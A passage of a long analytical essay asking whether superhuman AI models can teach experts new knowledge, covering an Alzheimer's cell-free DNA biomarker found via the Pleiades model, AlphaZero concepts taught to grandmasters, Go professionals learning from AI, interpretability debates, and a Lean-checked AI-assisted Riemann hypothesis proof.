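Goodfire wrote that earlier research had tied Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, and that nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to the disease. It cited two reviews of cell-free DNA in neurology. A third review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), had described a link nearly five months before Goodfire's announcement. It reported that Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy elderly people but significantly less of it at the usual peaks of about 166 and 500 letters. It also cited a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues, *Liquid biopsy shows differences in cfDNA fragmentation pattern between AD patients and controls*.

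So fragment length was not a new class of marker for Alzheimer's in 2026, although a single exploratory study had hardly established the link.

Related work existed on other brain diseases. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, studied fragment lengths in 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people. The work closest to Goodfire's result is on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles. Heuer, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, measured fragments in 192 samples from two separate groups. In both groups, patients had shorter fragments on average after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, though the difference was barely significant in the second ($p = 0.047$).

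Four years after the Alzheimer's abstract, Heuer and colleagues also wrote that nobody had explored the method in neurodegenerative disease. Two teams working on closely related questions made nearly the same claim of novelty, and both apparently missed the abstract. Conference abstracts are easy to miss, and this one does not seem to have led to much further work.

A narrower version of the finding may still be new. The 2020 result concerned the overall distribution of fragment lengths, whereas Goodfire's regression uses the relative lengths in particular regions. Stephen Cristiano and colleagues had already measured length region by region for cancer in 2019, using a method called DELFI that divides the genome into blocks of five million letters. But no earlier report seems to describe these 11 measurements, or to show that a regional pattern in one group of Alzheimer's patients also identifies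 patients in another. If this pattern holds up, it would add modestly to what people knew.

### What could have produced the pattern

The selection procedure alone does little to rule out luck. If none of the 2,478 measurements had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 50 would still separate the 81 people with an AUROC of at least 0.65 in one direction or the other. Requiring a measurement to succeed in 90 of 100 resamples removes those that depend on a few unusual people, but not those that fit the whole group by chance, because each resample contains about 63% of the same 81 people. The test on 25 new people makes luck an unlikely explanation.

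That test is weaker against a bias that both groups share. OPTIMA is the usual abbreviation of the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so the two groups probably came from the same city. They differed in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and in when laboratories processed the samples, which counts in the result's favour. But if both projects usually left patients' blood longer before processing than healthy volunteers' blood, the same artefact could appear in both.

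Fragment length is unusually sensitive to this kind of problem. Liu and colleagues explain that the type of tube and the delay before processing can both change the fragment profile, partly because white blood cells in the tube start to release their own DNA. Eating may also affect it. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within half an hour of a meal and fell later. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a methylation study of 35 patients and 35 controls, adds that DNA of the wrong size can pass through standard isolation methods unnoticed.

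Goodfire's ranking step would cancel a fault that shortened all fragments equally, but not the effect of extra DNA from white blood cells. The team chose its regions because they differ between cell types, including immune cells, so this DNA would affect some regions more than others.

The team also applied its final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62). It takes this as a sign that the marker is specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. The difference from 0.84 is too large to be sampling error, but it could also arise if the classifier fails on any samples from a different source, including those from Alzheimer's patients. To separate the two explanations, a laboratory would need to collect and process blood in the same way from people with each disease and from healthy people.

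No experiment has tested why fragment length predicts Alzheimer's. Goodfire suggests that disturbed gene regulation in dying cells produces the truncated fragments, but says that confounders could instead explain the predictive signal and that establishing a mechanism was beyond the scope of the work. It also notes that some of the informative regions lie near known Alzheimer's risk genes. This is weak support, because the search was already restricted to regions that matter in cell types relevant to the disease. A diagnostic marker doesn't need a known mechanism, as the colon-cancer feature showed, but it must reflect the disease rather than how the blood was handled.

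### Did anyone need Pleiades?

Researchers could have run the same regression without Pleiades. The method is standard, sequencing machines already record the length of every fragment, the regions came from published maps of methylation, and biologists had known for years that 147 and 167 letters are significant lengths. *BioByte 146*, an issue of the weekly newsletter Decoding Bio, gives the full network's AUROC on blood DNA as about 0.82, close to the regression's score, although the two scores may not come from the same people.

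Goodfire answers that the team used the model to decide where to look, which it calls "hypothesis triage". It explains in a customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, that Prima Mente had thousands of candidate signals and limited laboratory time to test them. This plausibly explains how the team came to study fragment length, and testing fewer signals also produces fewer chance matches.

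But the choice Goodfire describes was mostly between methylation and fragment length, and the team put both, along with cell types, through the same regression. Anyone with the data could have run that regression first. A researcher who had read the cancer literature would have had good reason to include fragment length, and one who had found the 2020 abstract would have had a better reason. The model seems to have kept this team from overlooking the signal, but that is stronger evidence of what the team expected than of how hard the signal was to find.

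Other researchers were already working in this direction. In March 2026, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues reported on DNA fragments from 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*. Their main result was a classifier for liver disease, and the lead researchers called their neurodegeneration results preliminary in The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026). Several of the team had worked on the 2019 cancer study. A study of this size takes far longer than the five weeks between the two announcements, so it must have begun independently of Goodfire's work.

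*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an undated entry in a European data archive, describes a fragment analysis that detected Alzheimer's disease in a study of 645 people, but gives no accuracy figure. The sizes of its other groups, 570 and 231, almost match those in the March paper, which suggests that both came from the same laboratory. If so, a group that did not use Pleiades also reached the Alzheimer's result, with several times as many people. Pleiades can only have brought the general finding forward by a short time, if at all. But another group would probably not have arrived at the same 11 regional measurements.

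### Reception and follow-up

Early coverage largely repeated the companies' description. Decoding Bio called the dominance of fragment length surprising, and the trade magazine GEN said that fragmentation patterns can act as "a novel class of biomarkers". Neither mentioned the earlier work on Alzheimer's or ALS, or how wide the intervals were.

Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way, and it promises a publication in its customer story. Neither company appears to have published those results by early December 2026. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a paper on Pleiades this year, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, but its abstract does not mention Alzheimer's disease or the fragment-length marker. The paper's acceptance is therefore little evidence for or against the biomarker claim.

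The claim of a "first major finding" depends heavily on counting only foundation models. The colon-cancer feature also came from studying what a network had learned, and its follow-up covered about ten times as many people as Goodfire's test. There are no results yet that show whether the Alzheimer's marker is major.

Prima Mente may be able to supply them. GEN reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK. The company could fix the 11 measurements and their weights in advance and apply them to several hundred people from outside Oxford, with patients' and controls' blood handled identically. If it also ran the best published methylation classifier on the same people, it could test whether fragment length does better.

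## Have superhuman game players taught experts anything new?

An idea in chess is easier to test than one in medicine, because anyone can play it out on a board and a strong program can estimate within seconds how much it gains or loses. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, so these games are the clearest cases of models that surpass human experts. It is harder to establish whether the idea behind a good move was new to experts and whether they can learn it.

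McGrath and colleagues had earlier searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't know, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the same experiment and adds some details.

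### Contrasting chosen and rejected lines

AlphaZero picks a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The search yields a preferred line of play along with many lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that a plan works by increasing some concept. They therefore looked for a vector $v$ that gives each position in the chosen line a higher score than the matching position in a rejected line:

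$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad\text{for every depth } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero. The inequality needs some margin in practice, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team also added rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, and ignored pairs of lines that the search rated almost equally.

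In one example, most players would press the attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. A vector that represents this plan should give higher scores to the positions after the queen move than to those in the lines AlphaZero rejected.

The starting positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The team kept those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The team reasoned that knowledge acquired late in training is more likely to be beyond what people know.

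The main layer the team searched has 16,384 activations. A few lines of play supply far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will almost always fit them. The result therefore depends on how well the team filtered the candidate vectors.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter tested whether a concept was useful to another player. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

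This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts the paper illustrates, students trained on prototypes learned faster than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first group reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. So the prototypes were good teaching material, but part of what the students learned from them was general chess skill rather than a particular concept.

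### The novelty score

For the second filter, the team ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the main directions in each set of activations. The novelty score compares how well the two sets of directions can reconstruct a concept vector $v$:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

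The $u_i^{h}$ are the directions from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are those from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions used. The score is the error of the best reconstruction from human games minus the error of the best reconstruction from AlphaZero's. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

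A positive score means that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, with both sets of games encoded by AlphaZero's network. It does not show that the idea was new to every chess player. Grandmasters may understand a plan that seldom comes up in their games, or that opponents usually prevent, and a coach may have described it in a book. Schut and colleagues did not compare the concepts with chess literature. They argue that such comparisons are subjective, because any description in words will resemble ideas that already have names.

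The score may also be biased towards novelty. The candidate vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so they would probably fit those games somewhat better even if the ideas were familiar. A useful control would be to extract vectors from grandmasters' games in the same way and count how many pass.

The team offers separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In the main layer they searched, activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The raw board inputs span almost the same number in both cases (728 and 730), so the difference arises inside the network. But these counts measure how the network represents the two sets of games, and the additional directions may not correspond to ideas that a person could use.

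### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never named or described the concepts.

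The paper reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice because the players saw it again while studying. Each player saw 24 to 32 different puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
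| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. The published version changes the count to 7 out of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6 points.

All four players improved, and the total rose by 22 percentage points. If every answer were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about 4 to 40 points. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

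The cause of the improvement is much less certain, because the study describes no control group. The puzzles came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was often wrong. A grandmaster who had just seen a dozen surprising answers might start rejecting natural moves and score better without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players already look for unobvious moves and should be harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, but one of these players began with no correct answers out of 12, so a general hint could have raised that player's score considerably.

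The team could have tested this by having each player study the solutions for some concepts and then solve new puzzles on both those concepts and others. A general change in approach would improve scores on both sets of puzzles, whereas learning the studied concepts would mainly improve scores on the first. The team made roughly this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

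The researchers also defined the correct move as AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, they gave no credit for that move if the player's reasoning was wrong, so the marking involved some judgement. In one position in the preprint, a grandmaster disputes AlphaZero's choice. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which usually goes with good play but isn't the same thing. An independent chess program could rate every answer, including those marked wrong, but outsiders can't currently do this because the team withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

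### Did anyone learn a concept?

One pair of puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. In the first, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, trading nine points for six by the usual count. White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if Black had not advanced the pawn.

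The second puzzle, from the same concept, starts with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the side of the board where White's king stands. Players normally avoid sacrificing pawns there. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, and called the plan useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea and that the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To clarify the concept, they mapped its relations to concepts that people have already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are too general to help a player decide when to sacrifice a queen.

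Like an unlabelled feature in a biology model, this concept is only a vector and a set of examples until someone states it as a claim, such as "in positions of this type, provoke the pawn before developing". The grandmaster may or may not have inferred such a rule. The best evidence of novelty is that the players called some moves "something new", since they know chess about as well as anyone. But they were commenting on individual moves and plans, and nobody asked other experts to search for precedents.

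### Learning Go from the moves

Go professionals could learn from a superhuman player without anyone inspecting its network. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. He says that playing it on the fifth has since become part of Go knowledge.

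Silver also says that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to Silver, professionals studied the new sequences, which became normal in top competition. He was describing his own team's work, but records of professional games also suggest that players learned from AI. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of these games, found that players' agreement with AI's preferred moves in the first 50 moves rose sharply after 2016.

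Copying moves doesn't necessarily improve play, so Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured quality directly. They examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after its own preferred move. The quality score is

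$$100 - (\text{win chance after KataGo's move} - \text{win chance after the player's move})$$

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a previously unrecorded sequence. After superhuman AI appeared, these new moves came earlier in the game and improved more than other moves did. They had scored an average of 0.61 points below other moves, and that gap shrank to 0.09 points.

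Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21.
- Players responded better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
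- The rise in novelty hardly changed when the team added 600,000 moves from AI games to the record, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI.

These results make pure memorisation unlikely and suggest that professionals learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions. However, a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be a memorised second choice. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise in novelty and whether novelty caused the better play. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but the timing and size of the change make AI the most plausible main cause.

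Professional Go players seem to have learned more from using AI programs themselves than from watching AlphaGo. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared the period after AlphaGo's victory with the period after October 2017, when players could run strong open-source programs, and found that professionals' decisions moved closer to AI's level mainly in the second period. A published game shows only one move per position, but a player with the program can try the move they would have played, see the reply and find out how much worse their move is. Players can learn a lot about why a move works this way, but only from the program's outputs.

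### More new moves, less variety

Play may have become less varied as it improved. *The dual edges of AI*, a 2025 study of Go players by S. Choi and colleagues, linked AI to players converging on fewer patterns. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on an online platform used less diverse openings as they gained experience with AI analysis. To check whether the analysis was responsible, the study compared platform updates that changed the AI feature with updates that didn't.

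This need not contradict the rise in new moves. Shin and colleagues counted whole-board sequences, and players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns in ways nobody has recorded.

The longer history of Go also makes it harder to blame AI for the loss of diversity in openings. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that this diversity peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before superhuman AI. It tends to be highest when the community of players is neither very small nor very large, and the decline came as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. The disruption after AlphaGo was modest and short when compared with four centuries of recorded games. A short disruption could still leave lasting knowledge if players settled on the new openings once they had learned them.

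### A change that began before AlphaGo

The same problem of timing affects a study of how complicated professional games have become. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To find the links, they placed a stone at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would control each area changed, and repeated this several times. The strength of the link between areas $i$ and $j$ is

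$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\bigl|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\bigr|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the forecast for area $i$. The bar marks an average over the random stones, and the $E$ terms adjust for the size of contested areas and the number of empty points next to each group. Cerioli and colleagues define tension as the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links. With two linked areas, this is simply the strength of their link. With three areas that all have links of the same strength, it is twice that. High tension means that a single move can affect several parts of the board at once.

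The study calculated tension for professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. Tension was roughly flat until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its level in earlier decades. Someone who simply compared games before and after 2016 would attribute the whole difference to AlphaGo, including the part of the rise that came before it.

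Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began around the time of early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone. But Go programs in 2008 still needed large handicaps to beat professionals, so they seem unlikely to have been teaching professionals a new style. The team also argues that a general improvement in skill can't explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs become stronger. That doesn't rule out other changes among professionals, such as who competed in major tournaments or how players trained.

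Shin and colleagues found little improvement in the quality of moves before 2016. If both measurements are right, professional games became more complicated for several years while players' decisions barely improved. Tension therefore seems to reflect a style of play, and a rise in tension is weaker evidence of learning than a rise in quality.

### What did looking inside AlphaZero add?

Grandmasters in the chess experiment studied positions and AlphaZero's preferred lines, much as a professional does at home with a chess program. They never saw AlphaZero's activations, which the team used only to choose and group the positions.

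The concept vectors could be valuable because they offer a way to group positions without anybody first naming what the positions have in common. A strong program can analyse any position, but it doesn't identify which of millions of positions contain something worth learning. People who read through games tend to notice plans they can already describe, although Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan found many recurring strategies that way for their 2019 book on AlphaZero's games, *Game Changer*.

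In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of a grandmaster-level network with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers could contain more concepts that people lack, though a poor match with human concepts can have other causes, as it can in AlphaZero.

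Schut and colleagues did not test whether their method of choosing puzzles teaches players better than a simpler method. Its first step used only AlphaZero's outputs, selecting positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. A test could compare three groups of players who study for the same amount of time. One group would study puzzles grouped by concept vector, another would study random puzzles from the pool selected in that first step, and a third would use an ordinary chess program. An independent program would then score every player's moves in new positions.

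Such a test could be small. If grouping by concept accounted for the whole rise from 25% to 47%, about 70 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the answers are independent. Six players per group could provide these by solving 12 puzzles each. Detecting a smaller advantage would require more players, who would probably have to come from outside the world's elite. Other researchers could run the test without access to AlphaZero, because the published supplement contains all the puzzles from the original experiment.

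## Can models that know more than people teach them new science?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans already had names for most of what happens on a chessboard. Biologists have names for much less of what a genome contains, so a model of genomes could hold patterns that are less familiar to people. Researchers disagree about whether people could learn new science from those patterns by inspecting the model.

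### The hopeful case

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, its model of human DNA, on 1.9 trillion symbols, which would take a person about 60,000 years to read at one symbol a second without a break. A network can process all of them, so it may pick up patterns that no person could have noticed. If it then predicts new data better than the best existing theory, its weights must contain information that the theory leaves out. Mengaldo cites weather forecasting and protein folding as fields where networks have sometimes outperformed methods based on human knowledge.

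Olah, who proposed microscope AI, is also optimistic about how much people could learn from a network. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he imagines something like decompiling a network into code that people can follow. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but he thinks people could understand it with enough work.

Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, pictures two overlapping sets, $H$ for the concepts people have and $M$ for those machines have. New science would come from the part of $M$ outside $H$. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo's move 37 came from a general concept in that region, which people have yet to work out. Similarly, when Goodfire announced a collaboration with Mayo Clinic on genomics models, it said the models may capture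 patterns "beyond current human understanding". This was a hope rather than a result, and Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

A successful model contains extra information, but that information may not be in a form people can learn from. A weather network could beat a physical model through thousands of small corrections, one for each valley and stretch of coast. The corrections would be real and useful, but a meteorologist who read them all might not learn any new principle.

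### The doubtful case

Posner and colleagues hold that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. They start from the difference between describing something and explaining it, which they illustrate with a standard example from the philosophy of science. If you know the angle of the Sun, you can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the length of its shadow. Only the first calculation explains its result, because the pole causes the shadow. A network could learn both calculations from a table of measurements, but you could not tell from its weights which quantity was the cause.

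They also cite a mathematical result about learning from observation alone. Suppose a network turns its input into a list of internal numbers $z$ and makes its prediction $\hat y$ by applying a function $g$ to them. For any reversible function $h$, another network could use different internal numbers and predict exactly the same thing:

$$z' = h(z), \qquad \hat y = g(z) = g\bigl(h^{-1}(z')\bigr)$$

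One network might store temperature and pressure, for example, while another stores two mixtures of them. The data can't show which description is better, so a preference for one must come from the network's design or training. Posner and colleagues see the same problem in symbolic regression, where many formulas can fit the same data. They note that most of symbolic regression's successes are rediscoveries of known equations.

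Their remedy is to build the preference into training. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would explain many different systems by recombining a small library of mechanisms. Training would minimise

$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_{e} \mathcal L_e$$

Here $\mathcal L_e$ is the prediction error for system $e$, $\Omega_p$ penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ is meant to encourage reusing mechanisms across systems. No existing model does all of this. The variables would also have no labels, so someone would still have to recognise that one of them was, say, mass.

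Doubters are right that good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned an underlying mechanism. But the hopeful case requires only that some models contain something worth learning, and Posner and colleagues accept that scale alone might eventually produce mechanisms. They also reserve the word "discovery" for explanatory knowledge, which excludes the colon-cancer feature, even though pathologists learned from it that tumour cells next to fat are a bad sign.

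### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

Inspecting a model can be useful even when it doesn't reveal mechanisms, if it helps scientists choose what to test. Mengaldo calls the data a network relied on the "machine view" and proposes comparing it with what experts already believe. If the two differ, the experts have a hypothesis to investigate. His two examples, heart recordings and extreme weather, illustrate the procedure but include no new finding. He also assumes from the start that the network has learned something causal.

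This intermediate position avoids the weakest claims of the other two. The network doesn't have to work like the world, because an experiment will determine whether the hypothesis is true. But hypotheses from inspecting the network must be right more often than those scientists would otherwise have tested, and few of the reported cases measured whether they were.

### Patterns without names

A finding that is far from existing concepts could be especially valuable, but people are also more likely to overlook it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, describe an imagined experiment that shows the difficulty. A researcher records the concentration $c$ of a substance in a moving fluid at each position $x$ and time $t$. Software then searches a library of possible terms for a short equation that fits, and returns

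$$c_t = -v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx} + k\,c - q\,\lvert c_x\rvert\,c$$

where $c_t$ is the rate at which the concentration changes over time, $c_x$ is its slope from place to place, $c_{xx}$ is the rate at which that slope changes, and $v$, $D$, $k$ and $q$ are constants. The first three terms on the right are familiar. The flow carries the substance along, diffusion spreads it out, and a reaction produces more of it. Nobody recognises the fourth. One could dismiss it as unphysical, but Rowan and Doostan reply that a researcher who accepts only familiar terms has ruled out discovery in advance.

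Rowan and Doostan call a learned model interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured part of a model that does. A new basic principle can't meet this definition, since there is nothing more basic to derive it from. They therefore question whether a finding can be both novel and interpretable.

Much of that conclusion follows from the definition. Kepler published his third law in 1619, about seventy years before Newton derived it from his mechanics. The law was true, new and useful in the meantime. Rowan and Doostan recognise this and value short formulas because someone may later find a derivation for them. They see little hope of deriving a large network's long chain of functions from physical principles.

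Researchers could also test the fourth term without understanding it. Suppose they set up a concentration that rises steadily along a tube, then one that falls equally steeply. Diffusion has no effect on a straight slope, and the effect of the flow has opposite signs in the two cases, so it cancels when they average the two rates of change at the same concentration. The average should be

$$k\,c - q\,s\,c$$

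where $s$ is the steepness. If making the slope twice as steep lowers the average by $q\,s\,c$, the term describes something real.

Features inside a network are harder to handle than this term because they don't come as formulas. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words for them. When OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would instead use a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript $M$, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from ours. They also say that a good new word should be neither too detailed nor too general, and that the concept should be just beyond what the learner already understands.

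There are good precedents for naming something before understanding it. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, decades before biologists knew what genes were made of. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new words for the length and variety of its answers, and made another word for what the model treats as a good answer. All three words start from ideas that people already have, so the experiments don't show that a word can convey an unfamiliar concept. A network that reads only DNA can't use words, so people would have to give a new word its meaning through examples and experiments.

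### The cost of checking

Software can extract features much faster than laboratories can test them. If a laboratory spent one week on each of the 82,525 features that Kendiukhov extracted from Geneformer, it would need almost 1,600 years. Let $f$ be the cost of extracting one candidate finding, $c$ the cost of testing it, and $p$ the share of candidates that are true and new. If the tests are reliable, each discovery costs on average

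$$\frac{f + c}{p}$$

With $f$ at \$100, $c$ at \$10,000 and $p$ at 2%, a discovery costs \$505,000. Reducing the extraction cost $f$ to \$1 saves only about 1%, while raising $p$ to 10% cuts the total to \$101,000. Better interpretability tools therefore help mainly if they make candidates more likely to be right, and a growing catalogue of features could raise the cost of each discovery.

Mathematics is different because computers can check a formal proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The same day, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independently written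 checker had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The next day, the Lean community certified the proof in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the proof was valid. Nobody had to understand the argument to do this. Biologists have no equivalent of Lean for checking claims about cells or blood.

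### Are more capable models harder to read?

Olah expects the answer to change as models improve. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Small networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Larger networks are clearer again because they can represent those concepts properly. Olah found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. He expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human ability, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

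This was a hypothesis in 2019, based largely on image networks. If it is right, models become difficult to read just as they begin to contain knowledge that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues also expect superhuman models to widen the gap. They doubt that a complete map of a network's features and circuits would solve the problem, partly because larger networks have more of both. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map hasn't been enough for them to understand the worm.

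There are two reasons for more optimism. First, a network's design affects how readable it is. Posner and colleagues cite work in which limiting attention's connections led to simpler internal circuits in models of up to seven billion parameters. Second, Evan Hubinger, who wrote the account of Olah's views, suggests that AI assistants could help people read networks. He thinks it plausible that interpretability would then keep improving, or at least level off, as models surpass human ability.

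### What people learned from the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof is a useful test of Olah's hope that people could understand an enormous but faithful piece of code. It has 17 million lines, the same order of magnitude as the Linux kernel, and mathematicians can trust every line. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

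Mathematicians benefited from the proof immediately, without reading it, because many theorems they had already proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

The general plan also became clear quickly. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function called zeta, which control how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. Apart from some trivial ones, all the zeros should have real part 1/2. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

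- The estimate limits how far certain weighted sums over primes can rise above their expected values. In arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line, the excess at $x$ is at most $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes.
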